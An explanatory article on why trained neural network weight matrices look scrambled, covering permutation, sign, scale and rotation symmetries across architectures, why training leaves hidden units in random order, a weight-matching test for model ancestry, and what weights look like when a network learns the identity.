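# Why trained weight matrices look scrambled: permutation symmetry and hidden identity-like transformations

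## What does it mean to call a trained weight matrix scrambled?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. A training algorithm starts with random values for these parameters and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. Most of the parameters are in weight matrices, the tables of numbers that each layer uses to turn its input vector into its output vector. A trained weight matrix often looks like noise when plotted as a heat map, with one coloured cell per number. It can look that way even when the layer does something as simple as copying its input.

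A weight matrix is scrambled when its rows or columns are in an arbitrary order, so a plot of it hides any structure that only the right order would reveal. Trained matrices are often scrambled, partly because a network's hidden units have no natural order. Reordering the units, and moving their weights with them, doesn't change the network's outputs.

### Layers, hidden units and activation functions

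In a feed-forward network, the simplest design, numbers travel in one direction from input to output. The input is a vector x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or an instrument's readings over time. The first layer multiplies x by a weight matrix W₁, which has one column per input number and one row per output unit. The entry in row i and column j sets how strongly input j counts towards unit i, so each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs. Each unit usually also adds its own constant, the bias, which is equivalent to the weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

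Next the layer passes each sum through an activation function f. One popular choice, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: f(z) = max(0, z). Another, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Activation functions make depth useful, because without them two matrix multiplications in a row, W₂(W₁x), amount to one multiplication by the single matrix W₂W₁. Most activation functions work on one number at a time. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls such a function pointwise, meaning that the i-th output depends only on the i-th input. In practice, every unit also applies the same function.

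A second matrix W₂ multiplies the results to produce the output, so y = W₂ f(W₁x). The units between the two matrices are called hidden units, and the data don't determine their order. Deeper networks have more matrices and more hidden layers.

### Axes with labels and axes without

*Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups* (Amey, Keeley and colleagues, 2021) describes a scrambled weight matrix as one that two linear transformations, one applied from the left and one from the right, would turn into a version with ordered input and output. The paper writes a network of n layers as y = FₙWₙ … F₁W₁x, where the F's are activation functions. The columns of W₁ follow the order of the input x, and the rows of Wₙ follow the order of the output y. The other axes of the weight matrices have no order, because the random starting weights supply none and backpropagation (the procedure that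 computes how to adjust each weight) does not require one.

Their own test case makes this concrete. DEERNet is a small network that takes a magnetic-resonance signal from a biomolecule and returns a distribution of distances between two magnetic tags in it. The simplest version has two weight matrices. Its input is 256 points in time and its output is 256 points on a distance scale, and Amey and colleagues could cut the inner layer that joins the matrices down to 80 units. Column 41 of W₁ comes after column 40 because one moment comes after another. Rows of W₂ run from short distances to long ones. But hidden unit 12 stands next to hidden unit 13 only because the computer happens to store them that way. (The chemists then searched for a rotation of the inner layer that would make its signals readable.)

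An axis is labelled if its order comes from outside the network and free otherwise. In the two-layer DEERNet, each matrix has one labelled axis and one free axis. With a third layer, the middle matrix has two free axes.

Labels need not form a natural sequence. Times and image positions do, so neighbouring columns represent neighbouring times or positions. Output classes such as "cat", "lorry" and "teapot" have no natural order. Their chosen order is recorded, so a reader can look up what row 7 stands for, but there is no such record for hidden units.

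### A worked example with three hidden units

A permutation matrix P describes a reordering. It is a square matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by P rearranges its entries. Multiplying a matrix by P from the left rearranges its rows, and multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ from the right rearranges its columns in the same way. Pᵀ undoes the reordering by P, so PᵀP is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged.

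Now replace W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ (and reorder the biases of the hidden units to match). The new network computes

W₂Pᵀ f(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP f(W₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x),

which is what the old one computed. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, give the two facts that the proof needs. The first equality holds because f(Pz) = P f(z): a function that treats every entry separately and alike gives the same values whether one shuffles before or after applying it. The second holds because PᵀP = I. This is the permutation symmetry of neural networks.

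Take a network with two inputs, three ReLU units and two outputs, no biases, and the input x = (2, 1).

| Hidden unit | Incoming weights (row of W₁) | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Outgoing weights (column of W₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 2, 0 |
| B | 0.5, 2 | 3 | 3 | −1, 1 |
| C | −1, 1 | −1 | 0 | 4, 1 |

Each hidden unit contributes its activated value times its outgoing weights, so the output is 1·(2, 0) + 3·(−1, 1) + 0·(4, 1) = (−1, 3). Listing the units in the order C, A, B changes both matrices:

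```
W₁ =   1    -1        PW₁ =   -1     1
       0.5   2                 1    -1
      -1     1                 0.5   2

W₂ =   2  -1   4      W₂Pᵀ =   4   2  -1
       0   1   1               1   0   1
```

The hidden values are now (0, 1, 3), and the output is still (−1, 3). The output cannot change because it is a sum with one term per hidden unit, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. Both matrices have to be changed together, since the new W₁ with the old W₂ would give (11, 4).

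Three units have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orderings, and n units have n! of them. The 80 hidden units of DEERNet have about 7 × 10¹¹⁸. For a layer of 128 units, still tiny by current standards, Deng and colleagues put the number at about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵. Separate hidden layers can change order independently, so their counts multiply, as *Hyper-Representations* (2021), a paper on learning from the weights of many trained networks, spells out. (If two units had identical weights, some of these orderings would coincide.)

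Reordering the units in two adjacent hidden layers reorders both the rows and the columns of the matrix between them. Jacobson (2024), in *Visualization of Permutation Symmetry*, illustrates this by drawing a network's weights as coloured squares and shuffling the rows and columns of the middle matrix, with matching changes to the matrices on either side. The middle matrix W₂ becomes P₂W₂P₁ᵀ, where P₁ reorders the hidden layer before it and P₂ reorders the hidden layer after it. Even a 3 × 3 middle matrix has 6 × 6 = 36 equivalent arrangements.

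### Sign, scale and mixing

Reordering a layer's units, along with their weights, is the only change that leaves the network's output the same for every pointwise activation function, provided all the units use the same one. Some activation functions allow other changes too, which Zhao and colleagues list by component.

Tanh is an odd function, meaning tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). One can therefore flip the sign of everything that enters a hidden unit and of everything that leaves it:

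W₁ → SW₁, W₂ → W₂S, where S is diagonal with entries +1 or −1.

Each tanh unit has two equivalent versions with opposite signs, so a layer with three units has 6 × 8 = 48 equivalent forms instead of the 6 from reordering alone. On a heat map with negative weights in blue and positive weights in red, flipping a unit's sign swaps the colours across its entire row.

ReLU has a scale freedom instead, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for any positive c:

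W₁ → DW₁, W₂ → W₂D⁻¹, where D is diagonal with positive entries.

In the example above, doubling unit B's incoming weights to (1, 4) and halving its outgoing weights to (−0.5, 0.5) leaves its contribution at (−3, 3). The factor c can be any positive number, so the equivalent networks here form a continuum, and the overall brightness of a row in the heat map means little by itself. Deng and colleagues point out that rescaling fails for tanh and the sigmoid, because stretching the input changes the shape of their curves.

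By far the largest freedom appears where no nonlinearity stands between two matrices. Then only their product matters, and

W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁) for any invertible matrix M.

After such a change, each hidden value can be a blend of all the old ones. Reorderings and rotations (orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles) are special cases. The statistician Cosma Shalizi connects this with the "rotation problem" of factor analysis, where many sets of underlying factors explain the same data equally well, in his notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023).

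A pointwise activation blocks this kind of mixing because it acts on each coordinate alone, while a rotation combines them, so the two do not commute (Bento and Seabra, 2026, *GaugeQuant*). For example, rotating the hidden sums (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the same rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71).

The difference matters for what one may read into a single unit. Shalizi warns that if neural networks have something like the rotation problem, then a network in which unit 37 responds to one particular face has exact equivalents in which no single unit does. That is right for a linear network. With a pointwise activation in between, the reordered copies still contain a unit for that face, perhaps now at number 12, and the warning loses a good deal of its force. The number of a hidden unit is arbitrary in both cases,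 but only free mixing dissolves the unit itself. (For several architectures theorems show that, outside special cases, no further freedoms exist.)

### Which axes are free in which architecture

The operation between two weight matrices determines how freely the axis joining them can be transformed without changing the network's output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) ranks the cases by how much freedom they allow. The activations GELU, sigmoid and tanh allow reordering the units. ReLU also allows splitting a unit into two partial copies that add up to the original, if the layer has room for them. The normalisation step RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its overall size, allows any rotation, and a purely linear connection allows any invertible mixing.

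Convolutional networks, mostly used for images, slide a small window of weights across a grid. Each unit of a layer is a channel, a map with one value per grid position. The weights have axes for input channels, output channels and position within the window. The position axes have a fixed order, because the top-left weight always multiplies the top-left neighbour. Deng and colleagues explain that all positions share the same filter, so one can reorder whole channels but not individual positions within a channel. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) likewise confines permutations to the channel axes. A person can therefore recognise an edge detector in a single 3 × 3 filter, even though the filters are in no meaningful order. Amey and colleagues remark that convolutional layers inherit this partial order and are easier to interpret than fully connected ones.

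Some designs further restrict how channels can be reordered. A grouped convolution splits its input channels into blocks and processes each block separately, and *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) counts only reorderings within a block. For 64 channels in 4 blocks of 16, that gives (16!)⁴ orderings, or about 2 × 10⁵³, compared with 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, for an ordinary convolution.

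In a residual network, each block adds its output to its own input through a skip connection. Channel 5 of the output is added to channel 5 of the input, so nobody can reorder one without the other. Deng and colleagues write this as the constraint that the permutation after a block must equal the permutation before it. The channels inside each block can still be reordered independently, but the channels that run along the skip connections must keep the same order across blocks.

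Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, have the same coupling on a larger scale. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the network carries a vector called the residual stream, and each block reads from it and adds its result back. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) shows that one can rotate the stream by any orthogonal matrix G without changing the network's output, as long as every block uses the same G. Each matrix that reads from the stream undoes the rotation, and each matrix that writes to it applies the rotation. Rotation preserves a vector's length, so it doesn't affect the normalisation step, provided one first folds the learned gain of each coordinate into the matrix that follows. The residual stream's coordinate axes are therefore as arbitrary as their order, but the whole network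 must share one choice.

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work side by side. A head multiplies each token's vector by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The scores set the weights of an average over a third set of vectors, the values, which come from a matrix W_V; an output matrix W_O then writes the average back to the stream. The heads' results add up, so one can swap heads freely. Within a head no nonlinearity separates W_Q from W_K, nor W_V from W_O. In the row-vector notation usual for transformers, Li and Shen write the resulting freedoms as

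W_Q → W_Q M, W_K → W_K M⁻ᵀ and W_V → W_V N, W_O → N⁻¹W_O,

where M and N are any invertible matrices and M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of M.

How a model encodes word order can reduce the query-key freedom. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares two common methods. Sinusoidal encodings add a position signal to the input and leave the freedom intact. Rotary encodings rotate pairs of query and key coordinates, which puts a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ that depends on the distance between the tokens. M then cancels only if it commutes with that rotation, so it can only rotate and scale within each pair. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the number of free parameters in M from 16,384 to 128.

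Each pair also rotates at its own frequency, so the pairs can no longer be swapped. Their order along the query-key axis is fixed in advance, but the direction within each pair is still arbitrary. The rotary encoding does not restrict the value-output side. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) adds that rescaling a whole head (queries up, keys down) still leaves the model's function unchanged under rotary encodings, and that models in which several heads share keys and values allow one such rescaling per group of heads.

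| Layer or component | Labelled axes | Free axes | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first matrix | Columns (input features) | Rows (hidden units) | Any order |
| Fully connected, middle matrix | None | Rows and columns | Any order on each side, matched in the neighbouring matrices |
| Fully connected, last matrix | Rows (outputs) | Columns (hidden units) | Any order |
| Convolutional layer | Positions in the window; colour channels at the input | Hidden channels | Any order of whole channels |
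| Residual block, inside | Positions in the window, if convolutional | Inner channels | Any order, separately for each block |
| Residual block, input and output | Positions in the window, if convolutional | Channels along the skip connection | One order for all connected blocks |
| Transformer feed-forward layer | None | Hidden units | Any order, separately for each layer |
| Attention, list of heads | None | Heads | Any order, separately for each layer |
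| Attention, query-key dimension | None; coordinate pairs under rotary encodings | Coordinates within a head | Any invertible mixing; under rotary encodings, a turn and a stretch within each pair |
| Attention, value-output dimension | None | Coordinates within a head | Any invertible mixing |
| Transformer residual stream | None | Stream coordinates | One order or rotation for all blocks |

The sign and scale freedoms come on top of this wherever the activation function permits them.

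### What a heat map of a scrambled matrix shows

A plot of a network's first weight matrix shows PW₁ for one permutation P out of n! possibilities. The function that the network learned does not determine which one. The plot therefore combines the learned weights with an arbitrary row order, and we can't separate the two by looking at the plot alone.

People read heat maps by looking for lines, blocks and gradients, which depend on which cells are next to each other. Suppose each row of an 8 × 8 matrix has one bright patch, at a different place along a labelled column axis, so that the patches form a diagonal band when the rows are in the right order. Of the 40,320 possible row orders, two show the clean band, one sloping down and one sloping up, and nearly all the rest look like scattered dots. Each picture is an accurate plot of a network that computes the same function. A noisy heat map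 is therefore weak evidence that the layer does anything complicated.

Some properties of the matrix do not depend on the order of the hidden units, so they can be read off safely. Neighbouring entries along a labelled axis keep their meaning. For example, a row of DEERNet's W₁ is a curve over time wherever the row sits in the matrix. The set of values in the matrix and its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) also stay the same.

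The singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions, also stay the same under any reordering or rotation, but the rescaling that ReLU allows can change them. Amey and colleagues write that the singular vectors, which are the directions themselves, are as scrambled as the matrix. This is true of a matrix between two hidden layers, but if one axis of the matrix is labelled, only the singular vectors on the other side are scrambled. If W₁ = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, then PW₁ = (PU)ΣVᵀ, so the shuffle P changes U, on the side of the hidden units, and leaves V, on the side of the input, unchanged.

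## Why does training leave hidden units in no particular order?

Ordinary training is equally likely to produce any of the n! orderings of a layer's n hidden units, because it applies the same update rule to every unit and the random starting weights are as likely to come in one order as in any other. Permutation symmetry alone does not guarantee this. It makes every ordering equally good, but a training algorithm could still produce some orderings more often than others.

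### A reordered network has a reordered gradient

Training minimises a loss L, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Write θ for the list of all the network's weights and Qθ for the same list after someone has reordered the hidden units. Q is a permutation matrix too, only a much larger one than P, because it moves every incoming and outgoing weight of a unit to its new place. The reordered network computes the same function, so it has the same loss:

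L(Qθ) = L(θ) for every θ.

The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Differentiating both sides with the chain rule gives Qᵀ∇L(Qθ) = ∇L(θ). Since QQᵀ = I, multiplying by Q gives

∇L(Qθ) = Q∇L(θ).

In words, the gradient of the reordered network is the reordered gradient of the original one. Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. Starting from the reordered network, it arrives at

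Qθ − η∇L(Qθ) = Q(θ − η∇L(θ)),

which is the reordered version of where it would have arrived anyway. This property is the equivariance of training: reordering before a step and reordering after it give the same result.

### One step by hand

An example network has one input, two linear hidden units (no activation function) and one output. The input is 1, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The incoming weights are a = (0.5, 0.1), the outgoing weights are b = (0.4, 0.2), and the learning rate is 0.1.

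The output is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.22, so the error is 0.22 − 1 = −0.78. For each unit, the gradient for the incoming weight is the error times the outgoing weight, and the gradient for the outgoing weight is the error times the incoming weight.

| | Original order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5 |
| Outgoing weights | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4 |
| Output | 0.22 | 0.22 |
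| Gradient, incoming | −0.312, −0.156 | −0.156, −0.312 |
| Gradient, outgoing | −0.39, −0.078 | −0.078, −0.39 |
| New incoming weights | 0.5312, 0.1156 | 0.1156, 0.5312 |
| New outgoing weights | 0.439, 0.2078 | 0.2078, 0.439 |

Swapping the new weights in the middle column gives exactly the new weights in the right-hand column. After the step, both networks output about 0.257, a little closer to the target.

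### Momentum, weight decay and Adam

If one training step commutes with reordering the hidden units, so does a run of any length, because each step starts from the reordered result of the step before. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* gives this induction for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. The original and reordered runs must use the same batches in the same order.

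The usual refinements of gradient descent don't change the conclusion. With momentum, each step follows a running average of past gradients, and reordering the units reorders that average in the same way. Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step, whatever the order of the units.

Adam, a popular optimiser for language models, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of its squared gradient. After correcting both averages for starting at zero, it changes the weight by −η·m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each weight's step depends only on that weight's own gradients, and the constants are the same for all weights, so if the gradient histories are reordered, the steps are reordered in the same way.

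Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. If someone fixes in advance that unit 12 is off at step 500, then moving a different unit into position 12 changes the run. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a realistic case in which exact equivariance fails. The paper recovers a version of equivariance by treating the choice of units as random. Every unit then has the same chance of being off, so the distribution of outcomes still doesn't depend on the order of the units.

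### From a random start to a random order

Standard initialisation draws all the weights of a layer independently from one distribution, whose spread may depend on the layer's size but not on a unit's position in it. The initial units are therefore exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If Q reorders the hidden units, θ₀ and Qθ₀ are equally likely starting points. Write T(θ₀) for the network that training produces from θ₀. Because training is equivariant, T(Qθ₀) = Q T(θ₀). Qθ₀ has the same distribution as θ₀, so T(Qθ₀) has the same distribution as T(θ₀). Q T(θ₀) therefore has that distribution too, which means that the trained units are also exchangeable.

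Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018), in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs*, proved that reordering the rows and columns of a middle matrix in a fully connected network leaves its distribution unchanged. This holds at every step of training, for any update rule that commutes with reordering. The first matrix has this property only for its rows and the last only for its columns, because their other axes correspond to the network's inputs and outputs, whose order is fixed.

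Training makes the weights dependent on each other, because all the units adjust to the same errors. But the units remain exchangeable, which is a weaker property than independence. Exchangeability applies to whole units, whose incoming and outgoing weights are reordered together, and not to individual weights in the matrix.

A trained network with n different hidden units was equally likely to end up in any of its n! orderings, so each had probability 1/n!. For DEERNet's 80 hidden units, that is about 1 in 7 × 10¹¹⁸. Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, add that this symmetry holds for the distribution that trained networks come from, but not necessarily for a finite collection of them. A million trained copies of DEERNet, for example, would contain almost none of the possible orderings.

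### Why the starting weights have to be random

Starting all the units with the same weights is not a useful way to avoid the disorder, because the same symmetry keeps them identical. Suppose both units in the example start with incoming and outgoing weights of 0.3. The output is 0.18, the error is −0.82, and all four gradients are −0.246. After one step all four weights are 0.3246, so the units are still identical. Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves more generally that if swapping two sets of parameters leaves the loss unchanged and the two sets are equal, their gradients are also equal. A layer of 80 identical units would therefore behave like a single unit throughout training.

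Random starting weights break the tie. They also determine the final order, at least once the data and their sequence are fixed. If one continues the worked example until the output reaches 1, the incoming weights end near 0.97 and 0.29. The larger weight is in the first position because the larger starting weight was there, and with the opposite draw it would be in the second. (How much of the starting noise itself remains in the trained weights is a separate matter.)

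### Gradient descent also commutes with rotations, but Adam does not

The proof for gradient descent used only one property of Q, that its transpose is its inverse, and all orthogonal matrices have this property. Gradient descent therefore also commutes with rotations in a linear layer, where rotating the hidden units leaves the loss unchanged. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread for every weight, rotation leaves that distribution unchanged, so every rotation of the trained layer is equally likely. The trained units can then be mixtures of any readable set of units, rather than just the same units in a different order.

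The proof doesn't apply to rescaling ReLU units. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the gradient for the incoming weights, so the rescaled network takes a different path in training. The proof still holds for flipping the signs of tanh units, with either gradient descent or Adam.

*Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that Adam commutes with reordering but not, in general, with rotation. This is because Adam rescales each coordinate separately. In its first step, m/√v is the sign of the gradient, so each weight moves up or down by the full learning rate. Rotating the two-unit network's hidden layer by 45 degrees gives incoming weights of (0.424, −0.283) and outgoing weights of (0.424, −0.141), and the output is still 0.22. One step of gradient descent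 changes the output of both the original and the rotated network to 0.257. One step of Adam with the same learning rate changes the original's output to 0.360 and the rotated network's to 0.367, so they no longer compute the same function.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) found the same split in transformers and in LoRA adapters (small pairs of matrices that people train on top of a finished model). Two rotationally equivalent models began to diverge at the first iteration when trained with Adam. Singh also compared nine optimisers on recovering a matrix from too few measurements. Gradient descent from a start near zero tended towards low-rank matrices, which have few non-zero singular values, but Adam did not. Making coordinates share Adam's running average of squared gradients gradually restored this tendency. Muon, a newer optimiser, passes Singh's test for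 rotations because it measures the size of a step by its largest singular value, which rotation doesn't change.

In some parts of a transformer, such as the query-key coordinates of an attention head, the symmetry allows free mixing. Adam may produce some mixtures more often than others because it works along the coordinate axes in which the weights are stored. The axes in these parts therefore needn't be completely arbitrary, even though counting symmetries suggests they are. Their order is still just as random wherever reordering is allowed.

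### What happens when two units meet

The n! orderings of a trained layer's n hidden units are separate points in weight space, all with the same loss. In *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) showed that saddle points lie on paths between orderings that differ by swapping two units.

The path starts at a minimum of the loss. Small steps bring the incoming weights (and biases) of two units closer together, and at each step gradient descent adjusts everything else. When the incoming weights and biases coincide, the two units compute the same thing. Outgoing weight can then shift from one unit to the other without changing the loss, as long as the sum stays the same, until their outgoing weights are equal. At this "permutation point" the units are indistinguishable, so swapping them changes nothing, and the path can run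 back down to the original minimum with the two units exchanged.

A permutation point has zero gradient and is either a local minimum or a saddle, where the loss falls in one direction and rises or stays level in the others. It also lies on a plateau with at least as many flat directions as the next layer has units. A layer of n units has (n − 1)/2 times as many of the simplest permutation points as equivalent minima, or 39.5 times as many for 80 units.

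Brea and colleagues then followed such paths in small networks that had learned to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 10, 15, 20 or 25 units, with six random starts per size. In most cases the loss rose steadily up to the permutation point, which made that point a saddle. The barrier was lower in wider networks, and accuracy on the training images fell only marginally. The merged pairs already had similar weights, so other pairs may well face higher barriers. The experiment also forced the units together, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training comes near these saddles. But it suggests a loss landscape in which every ordering has its own valley of the same shape and depth. The random starting weights determine which valley a run ends up in.

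Training does sometimes pull units toward the same weights. For two units with weight lists θₐ and θ_b, replacing both by their average lowers the sum of squared weights by ½‖θₐ − θ_b‖². Weight decay penalizes this sum, so if it is strong enough, the reduction in the penalty outweighs any accuracy lost by merging the units. Ziyin proves this for any pair of interchangeable parameter sets and also shows that gradient noise can have the same effect. With a large learning rate, SGD can settle at points where units are identical, even though plain gradient descent would leave those points.

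As evidence, he trained ResNet18, a convolutional network for images, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small pictures and measured how strongly the units in its second-to-last layer were correlated. The units formed groups of near-copies with weight decay, but rarely without it. Merging doesn't put the units in order, though, because exchangeability leaves the members of each group at random positions. They form a visible block only after sorting.

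### Using the order to test where a model came from

If the order of hidden units is random, the orders in two separately trained models should match no more often than those of two shuffled packs of cards. Zhu and colleagues used this to build a statistical test of whether two language models started from independent random initializations. A company can use the test when it suspects that someone has relabelled its model.

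In the basic version, one makes, say, 99 copies of the first model, each with its hidden units randomly shuffled, and measures how similar the weights of the original and of each copy are to those of the second model. If the models are independent, the original order is just one more random order, so its similarity score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. If the second model descends from the first, unit 12 in one still resembles unit 12 in the other, and the original order ranks first. The p-value (the probability of so high a rank by chance) is then 0.01, and it is exact regardless of the data used to train either model.

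Reaching a smaller p-value this way would take many more shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut:

1. Compare every row of a weight matrix in one model with every row of the same matrix in the other, by the angle between them.
2. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as large as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve.
3. Measure the rank correlation between the positions of the paired rows. For independent models the pairing is a random permutation, so the distribution of the correlation is known.
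4. Combine the p-values of all the layers. This is legitimate because one can shuffle each layer's hidden units separately.

The test was applied to 21 public models with the architecture of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta. Of the 210 pairs of models, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. Comparing Llama 2 with several of its descendants gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can represent at full precision. Comparing it with four independently trained models gave p-values from the weights between 0.16 and 0.60. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B.

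Comparing the text that models write is a less reliable way to identify ancestry than comparing the order of their hidden units. By the text measure, CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, was further from it than two unrelated models were. The order of the units is a better sign of ancestry because it has no effect on the output, so further training creates no pressure to change it. Llemma, another descendant, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2, and the inherited order was still detectable. Equivariance alone doesn't guarantee this, since two units could trade roles during training. The tiny p-value also doesn't show how many units kept their roles, because with thousands of units in each of 32 layers, even a modest correlation is enough to produce one.

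The best evidence on whether training imposes an order of its own is a control experiment by Zhu and colleagues. They trained two models with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo architecture on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the sequence of the data. If the data or the optimiser favoured a particular order of hidden units, the two models should have come to share it. Rank correlation tests on the weights found no significant sign of this, with p-values of 0.64, 0.79, 0.71 and 0.82 after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. This is what the proof predicts, although the experiment covered only one pair of models early in training, and a rank correlation would miss some kinds of shared arrangement.

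Anyone who copies a model can easily defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which erases the inherited order without changing the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. Each hidden unit in Llama's feed-forward layers has two rows of incoming weights, in separate matrices, so anyone who shuffles one matrix has to shuffle the other in the same way. The test pairs up the units of the two models twice, once using the signals from each matrix, and checks whether the pairings agree. Its scores aren't guaranteed to be exact p-values, but on the 141 unrelated pairs of models they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. On every related pair, the score was 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less.

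The same matching showed how Meta cut Llama 3.1-8B down to Llama 3.2-3B. In the first layer, the 8,192 hidden units that remained appeared to come from throughout the original 14,336, rather than only from the first 8,192.

### Where the argument fails

The proof assumes that the distribution of initial weights doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units, that the update rule treats all units the same way, and that reordering the units doesn't change the loss. If any of these assumptions fails, some orderings can become more likely than others.

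Hidden units can end up in a particular order, most simply when their starting values depend on position. For instance, a layer that starts as the identity matrix has a diagonal that stands out, and training may preserve it. Fine-tuning is a milder example because it starts from a trained network and keeps that network's order. The update rule can also depend on position. Zhu and colleagues mention an optimiser that sets each hidden unit's learning rate according to its index.

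The argument still holds in grouped layers, but for fewer reorderings. In a transformer with 32 attention heads of 128 coordinates each, reordering can't move a coordinate from one head to another, so the 4,096 coordinates on the query-key axis always come in 32 consecutive blocks of 128. A plot can therefore show block structure that training would not scramble, even though the order of the heads is random.

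Breaking the symmetry doesn't have to produce a readable order. Ziyin proposes adding a small fixed random offset to every weight, so that exchanging two units changes the loss. He wants to prevent units from merging, which only requires the offsets to differ. Because the offsets are random, the order they favour is random too. A readable order needs a preference that follows some meaningful pattern, such as a penalty that grows with the distance between connected units. With such a penalty, L(Qθ) = L(θ) no longer holds, so the proof, which starts from that equality, no longer applies.

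## What do the weights look like when a network has learned the identity?

A network that copies its input has a bright diagonal in a weight matrix only if the matrix's rows and columns are in the same order. A single layer that runs straight from inputs to outputs meets this condition. With a hidden layer, the weights may instead form a permuted identity, which has one bright cell in each row and column but in shuffled positions, or a dense table with no bright cells. Which of these appears depends on the activation function, the signs of the inputs and how strongly training favors small weights.

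### One linear layer

Suppose a layer f(x) = Wx with n inputs and n outputs is trained to reproduce x. Row 7 and column 7 of W both stand for feature 7, so the two axes share the same labels. The loss on one example is ½‖Wx − x‖², and its gradient with respect to W is (W − I)xxᵀ. If the training examples span the whole space, only W = I gives zero loss on all of them, and a heat map of W then shows a clean diagonal.

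Often the examples span only part of the space. Each gradient step then changes the rows of W only along directions that occur in the data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, derive where gradient descent ends up. For copying, the result is

W = Π + W⁰(I − Π),

where W⁰ holds the starting weights and Π projects onto the span of the data. The layer copies whatever lies in that span and applies its untouched starting weights to the rest.

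Suppose a layer with two inputs sees only the example (1, 1):

```
W⁰ =  0.2  -0.1        W =  0.65  0.35
      0.3   0.1             0.60  0.40
```

The trained W maps (1, 1) to itself, as it should, and still maps (1, −1) to (0.3, 0.2), as W⁰ did. No diagonal stands out, even though both axes have labels, because the projection onto (1, 1) has 0.5 in every cell.

How much data does a visible diagonal need? If the examples span k of n dimensions, the diagonal entries of Π average k/n. Starting weights typically have a size of about 1/√n. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, n is 784, so a single example contributes about 0.001 per diagonal cell against noise of about 0.036. The two are equal at k = 28, and with a few hundred independent examples the diagonal is plain to see. (Weight decay would also shrink the leftover starting weights.)

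### Two linear layers

With n linear hidden units between input and output, the network computes y = W₂W₁x. It copies its input exactly when W₂W₁ = I, so W₁ can be any invertible matrix as long as W₂ is its inverse.

Weight decay narrows the choice. If W₁ has singular values s₁, …, sₙ, its inverse has 1/s₁, …, 1/sₙ. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so the total squared weight of the two matrices is

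(s₁² + 1/s₁²) + … + (sₙ² + 1/sₙ²).

Each bracket is at least 2 and equals 2 only when s = 1. The total is therefore at least 2n, with equality exactly when W₁ is orthogonal and W₂ is its transpose.

Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) built on this fact in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*. A linear autoencoder is a network of this kind, trained to reconstruct its input, usually through a narrower hidden layer. With a penalty on the squared weights, only rotations of the hidden units still leave the loss unchanged, and W₁ is the transpose of W₂ wherever the gradient is zero. The penalty also shrinks the reconstruction. For a penalty of strength λ and a direction in which the data has singular value σ, the best network multiplies that direction by 1 − λ/σ², or drops it if σ² is below λ. With λ = 1, a direction with σ² = 100 keeps 99% of its size and one with σ² = 4 keeps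 75%.

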